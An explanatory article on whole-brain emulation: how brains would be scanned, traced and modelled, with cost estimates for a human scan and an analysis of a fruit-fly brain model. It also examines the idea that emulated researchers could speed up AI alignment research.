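# Whole-brain emulation and the claim that it could speed up AI alignment research

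## What a brain emulation is and what is claimed for it

Whole-brain emulation means running a particular brain as software. Researchers would map the brain's nerve cells and their connections, build a computer model from the map, and run it. If the copying worked, the model would behave as the original brain does, and for the same internal reasons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the idea as an engineering programme in a 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Models of worm and fly nervous systems already reproduce some of the animals' behaviour, but nobody has made a faithful copy of an animal's or a person's whole brain.

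Some people who work on AI safety are interested in human emulation because an emulated researcher might do years of work in months. The emulation would be software, which can run faster than brain tissue and can be copied.

### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. In most neurons of a mouse or a person, a large enough push sets off a spike, an all-or-none electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels down a fibre called the axon to the cell's contacts with other neurons. Edgar Adrian recorded such pulses from a single nerve fibre in the 1920s and found that a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent. Neurons in the human cortex often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second when there is little stimulation. Most neurons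 in worms seem to pass on smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

A synapse is a contact where one neuron influences another. An arriving spike releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and bind to receptor proteins on the far side. The receptors then raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, so the same spike can change one neighbour's voltage a lot and another's very little. Neurons also affect each other through slower, more diffuse signals such as neuropeptides, small molecules that can change how whole groups of cells respond over seconds to hours.

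A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first one in 1986, for the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans*, after tracing its cells by hand through printed electron microscope images. Electron microscopy shows where the synapses are and how big they are, but very little about the receptors and channels that determine what each one does, so the map is not much more than a wiring diagram.

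The wiring also changes. Plasticity means changes in synapses and neurons that result from their activity, and these happen at very different speeds. A synapse that has just carried a burst of spikes becomes weaker or stronger for up to a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength build up over minutes to hours, and neuroscientists think that learning and memory depend on them. Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. A connectome records the wiring at one moment, so a model built from it also needs rules for how the synapses and neurons change.

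### How an emulation would be built

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building and running a model.

Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Researchers insert electrodes, or engineer the neurons to glow when active, and record while the animal senses and moves. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch what changes, to learn about causes as well as correlations. They use some of these recordings to set the model's unknown quantities, such as how strongly a synapse of a given size acts, and the rest to test the finished model.

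Mapping a brain destroys it, because technicians fix the tissue chemically and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. They image every section, and software then traces each neuron through the stack while human proofreaders correct its errors. The subject of a human emulation would have to be dead already or agree to die.

In the last stage, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them according to the map, and run the model on a computer. They usually want a simulated body as well, because a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to and no way to act. If the model doesn't match the recordings, they have to work out whether the map, the equations or the measurements are wrong, and go back to the laboratory.

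*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) divides emulation into two parts, which is more useful for thinking about people. Scanning captures what is specific to one brain: which neurons connect, through which synapses, and how strongly. "Functionalization", the memo's term, means learning the general rules by which neurons compute and change. Scanning is comparable to obtaining the weights of an artificial neural network, and functionalization to obtaining the program that runs them, neither of which is useful without the other.

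### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, reserve the word *simulation* for a model that matches a system's outputs but does not necessarily reproduce their internal causes. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at some chosen level of detail. No one proposes to copy every atom, and whether a given level of detail is enough is still an open empirical question.

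Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different brains could have produced the same diary. If someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there is none. A simulation may therefore pass every test that resembles its training material and still fail in the new situations that arise in research.

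In the web edition of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same authors list what a model needs before it counts as even a minimal emulation:

- It covers approximately all the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of the synapses constrains its connections.
- It distinguishes between types of cell.
- It treats each neuron as at least a unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold.
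- It runs at the timescale of spikes.

Nothing on this list requires the model to learn. A frozen emulation, one whose long-term connection strengths never change, could satisfy every item without ever forming a lasting memory.

A model can meet the whole list and still be inaccurate. Accuracy has two parts. Fidelity is how closely the model's activity, responses and behaviour match those of the brain it copies. Faithful duration is how long the match lasts, measured in the emulated brain's own time. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* applies both to a model of a worm, which should react as the real animal would when someone pokes it or shines a light on it, and keep doing so without accumulating errors.

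Zanichelli and colleagues call a model whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original. This rule is sensible for a worm or a fly but loose for a human, because about 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. A model could leave out half the cortex and still qualify. The web edition has a stricter threshold of 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The volume condition limits how much cortex a model can omit more than the neuron count does, because the cerebellum fills only a tenth of the brain's volume.

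### The sizes involved

Nearly all the evidence about emulation comes from animals with very small nervous systems, so the same few numbers keep returning.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ of cortex | 420–460 mm³ |
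| Human | about 86 billion | roughly 170 trillion | about 1.2 million mm³ |

The traditional count of the worm's neurons is 302, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. The number of neurons grows by a factor of nearly 500 from worm to fly, another 500 from fly to mouse, and about 1,200 from mouse to human. The number of synapses grows even faster, because the average per neuron also rises, from about 360 in the fly to about 2,000 in the human.

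The human synapse count is the least certain number in the table. The 170 trillion figure comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, while Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion (±17%) for the neocortex alone and 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. If the neocortex figure is right, 170 trillion is more likely too low than too high.

### The proposal

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend and checking whether they do. It includes mathematical theory, experiments on trained models, attempts to understand a model's internal workings, and the design of tests and oversight. Much of its urgency comes from the worry that AI systems may become very capable before anyone knows how to make them reliably safe.

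*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) starts from that worry. It is a written dialogue between its organiser, who posts as jacobjacob, and the researchers Lisa Thiergart, Anders Sandberg and David Dalrymple (davidad). They discuss a plan that davidad had presented in a ten-minute talk. He thought it might produce human uploads (emulated people) before 2040, given unlimited funding. According to jacobjacob, there seem to be two ways to make the arrival of powerful AI go well. One is to slow down AI progress in general, and the other is to speed up alignment research relative to it by making the researchers more productive. Uploading the researchers looks like a third, in which "we 'simply' run them faster".

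Running a researcher faster fits more working hours into a day, rather than making each hour more productive as a better tool would. In jacobjacob's view, the idea was most similar to Superalignment, OpenAI's plan at the time to build an automated alignment scientist. Both would supply research labour as software. The claimed advantage of the upload is trust, because a mind of human origin might plausibly come with a better guarantee about its aims than a language model does.

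That guarantee depends on the difference between emulation and simulation. One shortcut discussed in the dialogue is to train a large neural network to predict brain activity, as language models predict text. Thiergart doubted that this would preserve the guarantee, because such a network might match a human's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. This is the same problem as with the diary, but at the level of brain activity. Sandberg expected the structural constraints of a real emulation to make a human-like mind more likely than a "humanish" one, and thought that experiments on the emulation could settle which it was.

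A later version of the proposal adds copying. The most common suggestion in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is to duplicate trusted people and run them at digital speeds during the critical period around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI able to do most human cognitive work). People have also suggested enhancing an emulation step by step into a superintelligence, or studying one as an example of human values. Neither of these other ideas depends on getting more research done per year.

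### Speed, labour and research progress

"Ten times faster" can mean at least three things, and people often switch from one meaning to another within the same argument.

The speed multiple of a single emulation is emulated time divided by clock time. At 5×, five hours pass for the emulated person in each clock hour. Labour is the number of researcher-hours that all the emulations supply per clock hour. It equals the number of copies times the speed multiple times the share of emulated time they spend working. Ten copies that run at 5× and never rest supply 50 researcher-hours per clock hour. The research multiple is the rate of research progress with emulations divided by the rate without them, so it equals 1 if emulations make no difference.

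The speed multiple can be much larger than the research multiple. Five copies at ordinary speed supply as much labour as one copy at 5×, but only the fast copy can finish a year-long train of thought in 73 days. The five slow copies can divide the work only where one part does not depend on another. If 1,000 human researchers already work on the problem, either arrangement adds half a percent to the field's labour. Unless the emulated researcher is exceptional, the research multiple will then be very close to 1, even though the fast copy's speed multiple is 5.

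The proposal is about the research multiple, which depends on much more than speed. Fidelity comes first, because a copy with damaged judgement may produce nothing useful however fast it runs. Faithful duration limits how long a copy can work in a single stretch. This limit is measured in emulated time, so a faster copy reaches it sooner. At 5×, a copy that stays faithful for one emulated day reaches the limit after 4.8 clock hours. Its operators would then have to restart it from the original scan, without whatever it had worked out. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* leaves open whether an upload might resemble H.M., a famous patient who could not form new memories.

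The amount of labour depends on how fast the emulations run and how many copies there are, and cost limits both. Every copy uses computing hardware that could run AI systems instead, and the money spent on it could pay human researchers.

Emulations that arrive after the first dangerous AI systems cannot help make those systems safe. A later arrival also changes the baseline for measuring any speedup, because the rate of research without emulations includes whatever AI is contributing by then.

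The last factor is the share of research that consists of thinking. An emulated researcher reads, reasons, writes and plans faster, but training a large model to test an idea does not speed up. If the training takes a month, a researcher running at 5× speed experiences a five-month wait for the result.

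## Mapping the wiring: what has been scanned and what a human scan would take

The largest finished connectome is that of a male fruit fly, with about 166,700 neurons. A human brain has roughly half a million times as many. Whether anyone could map one depends on the speed and cost of each stage.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians preserve a brain by pumping chemicals through it before they remove it. For electron microscopy, they also stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible, and set it in hard resin before cutting.

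The thinnest structures determine how sharp the images have to be. The finest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is narrower. To follow the axons and recognise the synapses, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, assume that tracing can work with cubic voxels smaller than 18 nanometres, or with elongated ones up to 13 nanometres wide and 46 deep. They note that tracing also depends heavily on good staining and undamaged sections.

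Software then aligns the images into a stack and divides the stack into separate cells. Much of this work uses flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel and find all the other pixels that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). Sometimes the software breaks one neuron into pieces (a split error) or joins two neurons into one (a merge error). An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so even a very rare error can separate the axon from its synapses unless a proofreader catches it.

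### Three ways of taking the images

Electrons penetrate only a few hundred nanometres into tissue, so technicians either cut very thin sections or repeatedly image the surface of a block and shave it off. Multi-beam microscopes save time by scanning many small patches at once. A 61-beam microscope priced at about $4 million took 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human cortex. A cheaper design steers its beam across nine neighbouring tiles before the sample has to move. Collins and colleagues report a projection that four of these microscopes, at about $500,000 each, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days.

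Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a conventional light microscope can resolve finer detail. Such a microscope cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells in water, loosen the proteins so that they can move apart, and then add water. Routine protocols enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times in each direction, and recent ones reach 40 times. At 16-fold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to separate them.

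In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues showed that light microscopy can be sharp enough to trace all the neurons in a small block of mouse brain. Their method, LICONN, imaged about 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues rate the resulting reconstruction as comparable in accuracy to the best electron microscopy. Because LICONN uses light, researchers can also fluorescently label chosen proteins and see them in the same volume.

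X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so it doesn't have to be cut into thin sections. The beams, which come from large particle accelerators called synchrotrons, damage the tissue they image. The radiation dose needed rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so detail five times finer requires 625 times the dose. Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025), in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure*, limited the damage by cooling their samples below 95 kelvin and embedding them in a resin developed for the nuclear and aerospace industries. They also used software to correct for warping, and reached a resolution of 38 nanometres, but in a piece of mouse brain measuring only 10 × 10 × 5 micrometres. In a sample that received a lower dose, annotators working from the X-ray images alone found 225 of the 338 synapses that electron microscopy later showed.

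| | Electron microscopy | Expansion and light microscopy | X-ray imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail achieved in brain tissue | voxels 4 nm wide and 33–45 nm deep | 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth (LICONN) | 38 nm, in a tiny sample |
| Time for one instrument to image 1 mm³ | 326 days (61 beams); about 150 projected for the cheaper design | about 285 days at LICONN's rate | about 1 minute, but at 300 nm |
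| Molecular information | very little | about 20 proteins, over several rounds | a few distinct labels at most |

The one-minute figure comes from SYNAPSE, a consortium of synchrotron laboratories that plans to image a whole human brain. At 300 nanometres its images will show where cells lie and where the long-range fibres run, but not individual synapses.

### What researchers have mapped by late 2026

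About ten complete worm connectomes now exist, covering both sexes and five stages of development. For the fruit fly, a large collaboration published the first connectome of a whole adult brain, from a female, in 2024, and other groups have since used it to build models that run on computers. That map covered only the brain. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain together with the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This let them trace pathways from sense organs to the motor neurons that drive muscles. They found that the sensory neurons with the most influence on a motor neuron are those in the same part of the body.

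The male map, which also includes the nerve cord, followed in September 2026 after a decade of work by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and others. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives a count of 166,700 neurons, and Januszewski and Jain report 125 million synaptic connections. The usual figure of about 50 million synapses for an adult fly covers only the brain. With complete maps of more than one fly, researchers can begin to measure how much wiring differs between individuals. Anyone copying a particular brain needs to know this, because it indicates how much of the wiring a generic map would get wrong.

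The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a finished whole-brain map. Several groups have imaged its entire brain at synaptic resolution, and software has traced the cells. But in September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming. They also announced a whole-brain dataset that includes the molecular types of neurons, and released a preliminary one that combines neural activity and wiring from the same fish.

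In mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece is still a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project. Software counted about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in it. According to Princeton University (2025), researchers had recorded the activity of the mouse's neurons while it watched short video clips, so the dataset covers both structure and function. Proofreaders have fully corrected only about 2% of the neurons.

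Newer mouse work has not yet produced a much larger map. *Scaling up X-ray holographic nanotomography for neuronal tissue imaging* (2025) puts the limit so far at 1.5 mm³. A Harvard-led project aims to image 10 mm³ of the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. According to the NIH grant summary *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), this volume is a fiftieth of the mouse brain, and the data should exceed tens of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample, and the wider programme should take many years, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

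The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the brain. Surgeons removed it from the temporal cortex of a patient with epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the reconstruction in 2024, which contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Their first release included 104 proofread cells.

### The cost of correcting the tracing

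The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including everything from tissue preparation to proofreading. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Faster microscopes and AI tracing have lowered the cost, mostly by reducing human labour.

The $100 figure does not apply to mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Proofreading just the local part of the axon of one mouse pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. For the human sample, reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron. Whole neurons would probably take longer, because the slab was only 170 micrometres thick and many axons must have extended beyond it. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a mammalian electron microscopy project.

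Progress looks fastest in proofreading. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, proposes many ways of assembling neuron fragments and uses a second model to judge which assemblies have plausible shapes. On high-quality images, it made proofreading 84 times more productive. Google has since improved it by adding synthetic neurons to its training data. Still, Januszewski and Jain write that verifying and annotating a fly brain takes years of human effort.

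Cell barcoding might avoid much of the proofreading. A virus carries genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if a section between them is missing. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, has previewed a pilot of its version, PRISM, in part of a mouse's hippocampus. Some neurons can share a combination. With 25 markers that are each present or absent, there are about 34 million combinations for the human brain's 80-odd billion neurons. But Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons would have the same combination as a neuron they connect to.

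The harder problem is getting the virus into every cell, since the best virus researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches 5–20% of cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the markers, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need the gene treatment before death.

### What a human scan would take

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad estimated the cost of the microscopes needed to scan a human brain. He started with 1,400 cm³ of tissue. Expanding it 11-fold in each direction multiplies the volume by 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres. He assumed that a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane of the sample at a time, would image 10,000 cubic micrometres of expanded tissue per second. At that speed, the scan would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds, or about 6 million microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 600,000 microscopes,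 which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

A rough estimate from 2026 comes to only 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion.

| | davidad, 2023 | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue to scan | 1.4 million mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Original tissue imaged per microscope-year | 0.24 mm³ | 75 mm³ |
| Microscope-years | about 6 million | about 16,000 |
| Length of the scan | 10 years | 1 year |
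| Microscopes | 600,000 | 16,000 |
| Price of each | $200,000 | up to $250,000 |
| Total for microscopes | $120 billion | about $4 billion |

Almost all of the difference comes from the assumed speed of a single microscope. The totals understate the difference because the two scans last for different lengths of time. If the scan in the 2026 estimate were spread over ten years, it would need only 1,600 microscopes, costing about $400 million, 300 times less than davidad's figure.

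Only a small part of that speed has been demonstrated. At the rate LICONN achieved, one microscope running continuously would image about 1.35 mm³ of original tissue a year, nearly six times what davidad assumed. Imaging a human brain would then take about 900,000 microscope-years. To finish in ten years, the microscopes would cost about $22 billion at $250,000 each.

The 2026 estimate gets from 900,000 down to 16,000 by assuming a further 56-fold gain. That figure comes from ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope that the Allen Institute built to image large volumes of expanded tissue, and the estimate assumes that similar optics could record LICONN-sized voxels just as quickly. The existing instrument cannot do this, so the $4 billion estimate depends on a microscope that nobody has built yet. The journal version of *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*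 gives ExA-SPIM's finest voxels as 1,000 × 1,000 × 2,500 nanometres. Even 24-fold expansion would reduce their effective size only to 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres, which is probably too coarse for tracing. To match LICONN's voxels, the tissue would have to expand about 100-fold.

The same paper considers three other hypothetical combinations of microscope and expansion method. The fastest uses a microscope that images the top layer of a gel, dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light and moves down to the next. Wang and colleagues tried it on a mouse's olfactory bulb at 2-fold expansion and could reconstruct axons, but not all the synapses or dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals). If it worked equally fast at 4.5-fold expansion, a human brain would take about 11,400 microscope-years. At $300,000 per instrument, a one-year scan would cost $3.4 billion. The other two use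 different light-sheet microscopes with 24-fold expansion and would need 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years, with one-year scans costing roughly $39 billion and $65 billion respectively. All three rely on published instruments and expansion methods, but the microscope time varies almost 50-fold, so $4 billion is better read as an optimistic target than as a current price.

Electron microscopy would be slower than the optimistic expansion schemes, though it is the more mature method. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam systems would need about four years for a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 instrument-years. At $4 million per instrument, the machines for a ten-year scan would cost around $77 billion before maintenance.

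Davidad instead proposed expanding the brain and imaging it with X-rays, at a cost of $3 billion for 300 synchrotron beamlines over ten years. The proposal assumed that imaging time would fall tenfold, from 600 to 60 seconds per cubic millimetre. SYNAPSE works at that rate, but on unexpanded tissue. In theory, expanding tissue tenfold turns 300-nanometre voxels into effective 30-nanometre ones, but it also leaves gaps in the tissue, which makes contrast a problem for X-rays. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) reported enough contrast to show cell bodies, which are hundreds of times larger than a synaptic gap.

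The microscopes are also only part of the cost. Storing the raw images at one byte per 18-nanometre voxel would take 206 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), which Collins and colleagues estimate would cost about $2.3 billion. Compression could make this a minor expense, since one method has shrunk electron microscopy data up to 128-fold without noticeably harming the tracing. A more basic difficulty is that a human brain enlarged 24 times would be over 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it into blocks. No one has a proper method for doing this, before or after expansion, without losing tissue at the cuts.

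Proofreading could cost more than the rest of a human scan combined. At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain applied to every neuron, that would fall to 3.6 billion hours, which would cost $36 billion at $10 an hour. At that rate, keeping the cost under $4 billion would limit human work to about 17 seconds per neuron. Most of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells, which may be easier to proofread than average, but a human scan still makes sense only if software does nearly all of the correction.

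### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscope images give little direct evidence of receptors, ion channels or which neurotransmitter a synapse uses. Gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one neuron to another, are hard to find because they are only about 2 nanometres wide. Neuromodulators, which are diffuse signals such as neuropeptides, can act on neurons that have no synapse with the source, so a list of synapses misses part of their influence.

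Davidad thought that if the plan failed, this missing information would be the most likely reason. People react within fractions of a second, he reasoned, so individual neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals can't diffuse far in that time, except across the tiny gap at a synapse, so other fast signals must be electrical. Electrical signals in tissue depend on voltage differences across membranes, and proteins embedded in the membranes control those voltages. He guessed that there are at least dozens of kinds of these proteins that behave very differently. A scan would have to measure the density of each kind at each location, as well as trace the wires. He gave membrane proteins about a 70% chance of being a blocker, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, about 30%.

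This reasoning is a good argument for considering membrane proteins but a weaker one for ignoring everything else, because learning also involves slower chemical changes inside cells.

There may be a way around the problem. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who works on connectomes, has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron and that shape alone could identify them. If cells of one type behave alike at every synapse, the wiring diagram already contains most of the information needed. Davidad doubted this because he thought that much of memory lies in the relative densities of receptors at different synapses, which change with experience. But he also suggested a test, which was to label the proteins in samples from every brain area and check whether their densities can be predicted from the visible structure. If they can, a fast scan without labels would be enough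 for the rest of the brain.

Protein labelling has improved a good deal since then. LICONN's developers imaged markers for excitatory synapses, which push the next neuron towards firing, and inhibitory synapses, which hold it back. They also labelled the protein connexin-43 to show gap junctions in astrocytes, a type of glial cell. A neural network then learned to predict the positions of some synaptic markers from the structural image alone, with high accuracy on data it had not seen. This is a small version of the test davidad wanted. The synaptic markers show where a synapse is and which kind it is, but not how many receptors of each type it has.

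Other expansion protocols can now show about 20 proteins in the same tissue, though only in small samples, by washing out one set of labels and adding the next. That is close to the lower end of davidad's "dozens". Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording from living neurons and then mapping the receptors in the same cells, to find the smallest set of proteins that predicts how a synapse behaves. Nobody can say how many labels a human scan needs until someone does this.

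The number of proteins greatly affects the cost, because each extra round means imaging the whole brain again. If a microscope could read five proteins at a time, 20 would take four rounds, and the 16,000 microscope-years would become 64,000. Leaving some proteins out to save money would be risky, because a method that dissolves each layer after imaging it leaves no tissue to re-image if an unlabelled protein turns out to matter.

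## Turning a wiring diagram into a running model and testing it

A wiring diagram is enough to build a running model, even without protein measurements. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes one built from the connectome of a female fly's brain and a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. The model has 127,400 neurons, all with the same electrical properties, and several later fly projects build on it.

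### From synapse counts to equations

The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a simple kind of point neuron. Two quantities describe each neuron at any moment: u, its voltage above the resting level, and g, the input it is receiving, also in millivolts. With time in milliseconds, they follow two equations:

du/dt = (g − u) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

In the first equation, the voltage moves slowly towards the level of the input because the membrane takes about 20 milliseconds to respond. Without input, the voltage falls back to rest, which is the "leak". In the second equation, the input fades over about 5 milliseconds.

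A spike in an upstream neuron changes g after 1.8 milliseconds. It adds 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two neurons, so a connection with ten synapses adds 2.75 millivolts. If the upstream neuron is inhibitory, the spike subtracts the same amount. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45, so the neuron fires when u reaches 7 millivolts. It then drops back to rest and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

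The connectome supplies the synapse counts. The signs (excitatory or inhibitory) come from software that predicts the neurotransmitter at each synapse from the electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treat a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output synapses seem to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. The excitatory group therefore includes the roughly 7% of neurons that seem to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, although these chemicals often act as slow modulators.

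Shiu and colleagues tuned only one value, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and took most of the others from earlier experiments and models. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model does not include learning, and every neuron is silent until something excites it.

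### How much input makes one neuron fire

Take a resting neuron whose excitatory inputs all fire at once. It needs 7 millivolts and each synapse supplies 0.275, so 26 synapses might seem to be enough. But most of the input fades before the voltage can catch up with it. If the input starts at g₀, the solution of the two equations is

u(t) = (g₀ / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The rise in voltage peaks after 9.2 milliseconds at 15.7% of g₀. A single synapse therefore raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts, and 162 synapses have to act together before the neuron fires, nearly half of the roughly 360 that an average fly neuron receives.

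Steady input needs far fewer synapses, because each new spike adds to g before the effect of earlier spikes has faded. The voltage settles near the average level of g, which is the number of synapses, times the spikes per second at each, times 0.275 millivolts, times 0.005 seconds. Holding the voltage at 7 millivolts takes about 5,100 synaptic events a second, which 51 synapses can supply if each receives 100 spikes a second.

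### Point neurons and compartment models

A point neuron model leaves out where those 51 synapses sit on the cell, which changes their effect in a real neuron. A signal that arrives at the tip of a long, thin branch may be very weak by the time it reaches the place where spikes start, although ion channels along the way can amplify it.

A compartment model divides the neuron into short pieces, each with its own voltage. At every time step, the computer adds up the currents that enter and leave each piece. These currents flow through synapses, through ion channels that open and close as the voltage changes, and to or from neighbouring pieces at a different voltage. The equations for the channels usually follow those that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the squid's giant axon.

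Such a model can capture more, but it takes more computation and needs values for all its channels. Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the connectome does not give a neuron's electrical properties. OpenWorm, a long-running project to simulate the worm in detail, has direct recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and infers the rest from other species. A detailed model also needs an accurate connectome. Higuchi and colleagues simulated part of the fly brain with detailed channel equations in 2022, before a full connectome was available, and had to guess the connections from how close the neurons were to each other. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that such early models had little power to predict what specific neurons do.

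The simplification may also be harmless for many fly neurons because the cells are small. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used one compartment for nearly every cell in its model. The exception was CT1, a neuron that spans the whole optic lobe (the part of the brain that processes signals from the eye). The model used hundreds of compartments for CT1 because the neuron's parts are electrically almost separate. Human cortical neurons are much larger than most fly neurons, so success with point neurons in the fly is weak evidence that they would be enough for a person.

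### What the 91% and 95% figures count

People often describe the model by Shiu and colleagues as 91% or 95% accurate. The 91% is the share of 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. The predictions are qualitative, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar, whether switching it on makes the fly extend its proboscis, or whether silencing it makes the fly less likely to drink.

Most of them, 106 in all, come from a single screen. Shiu and colleagues used flies that each had one cell type made sensitive to light. For each cell type, they shone a red laser on ten flies and watched whether the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, extended. In the model, they made the same cell type fire 50 times a second and checked whether MN9 fired at all.

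| | Rostrum extended in real flies | Rostrum did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 cell types | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. The second figure probably comes from here, though the paper describes the result only as "greater than 90% accuracy". The paper also gives 95% as the share of predictions that stayed the same after a change to one of the model's settings.

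Most cell types in the screen play no part in extending the proboscis, so predicting "no" for every one would have scored 87%. The model's positive predictions are better evidence. Ten of the 11 were correct, whereas 11 cell types picked at random would have included only one or two that were. But the model missed 4 of the 14 cell types that do extend the rostrum, and it produced five more false positives when Shiu and colleagues drove the cells at 200 spikes a second instead of 50.

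Excluding the screen, accuracy falls to 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. The model correctly identified all ten cell types already known to respond to sugar in the feeding circuit, and eight of the ten as able to trigger feeding on their own. It did worse at identifying which cell types are necessary for feeding: earlier experiments had found five, but silencing each of them in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than a fifth in only three cases.

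Some of the successes were discoveries. Researchers had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9 but, unlike bitter-taste neurons, could not stop it from responding to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then tested real flies and found the same pattern. Tuning can't easily explain this match, because the researchers had set the model's one free parameter using sugar alone.

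The grooming circuit provided another good test. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. By the arithmetic above, the first group would bring aBN1 to its threshold by firing about 49 times a second, and the second by firing about 65 times a second. A count of direct synapses therefore suggests that either group could activate aBN1, but in the model only the first did so strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit aBN1. When Shiu and colleagues silenced these three in the model, the second group could activate aBN1 as well, but nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

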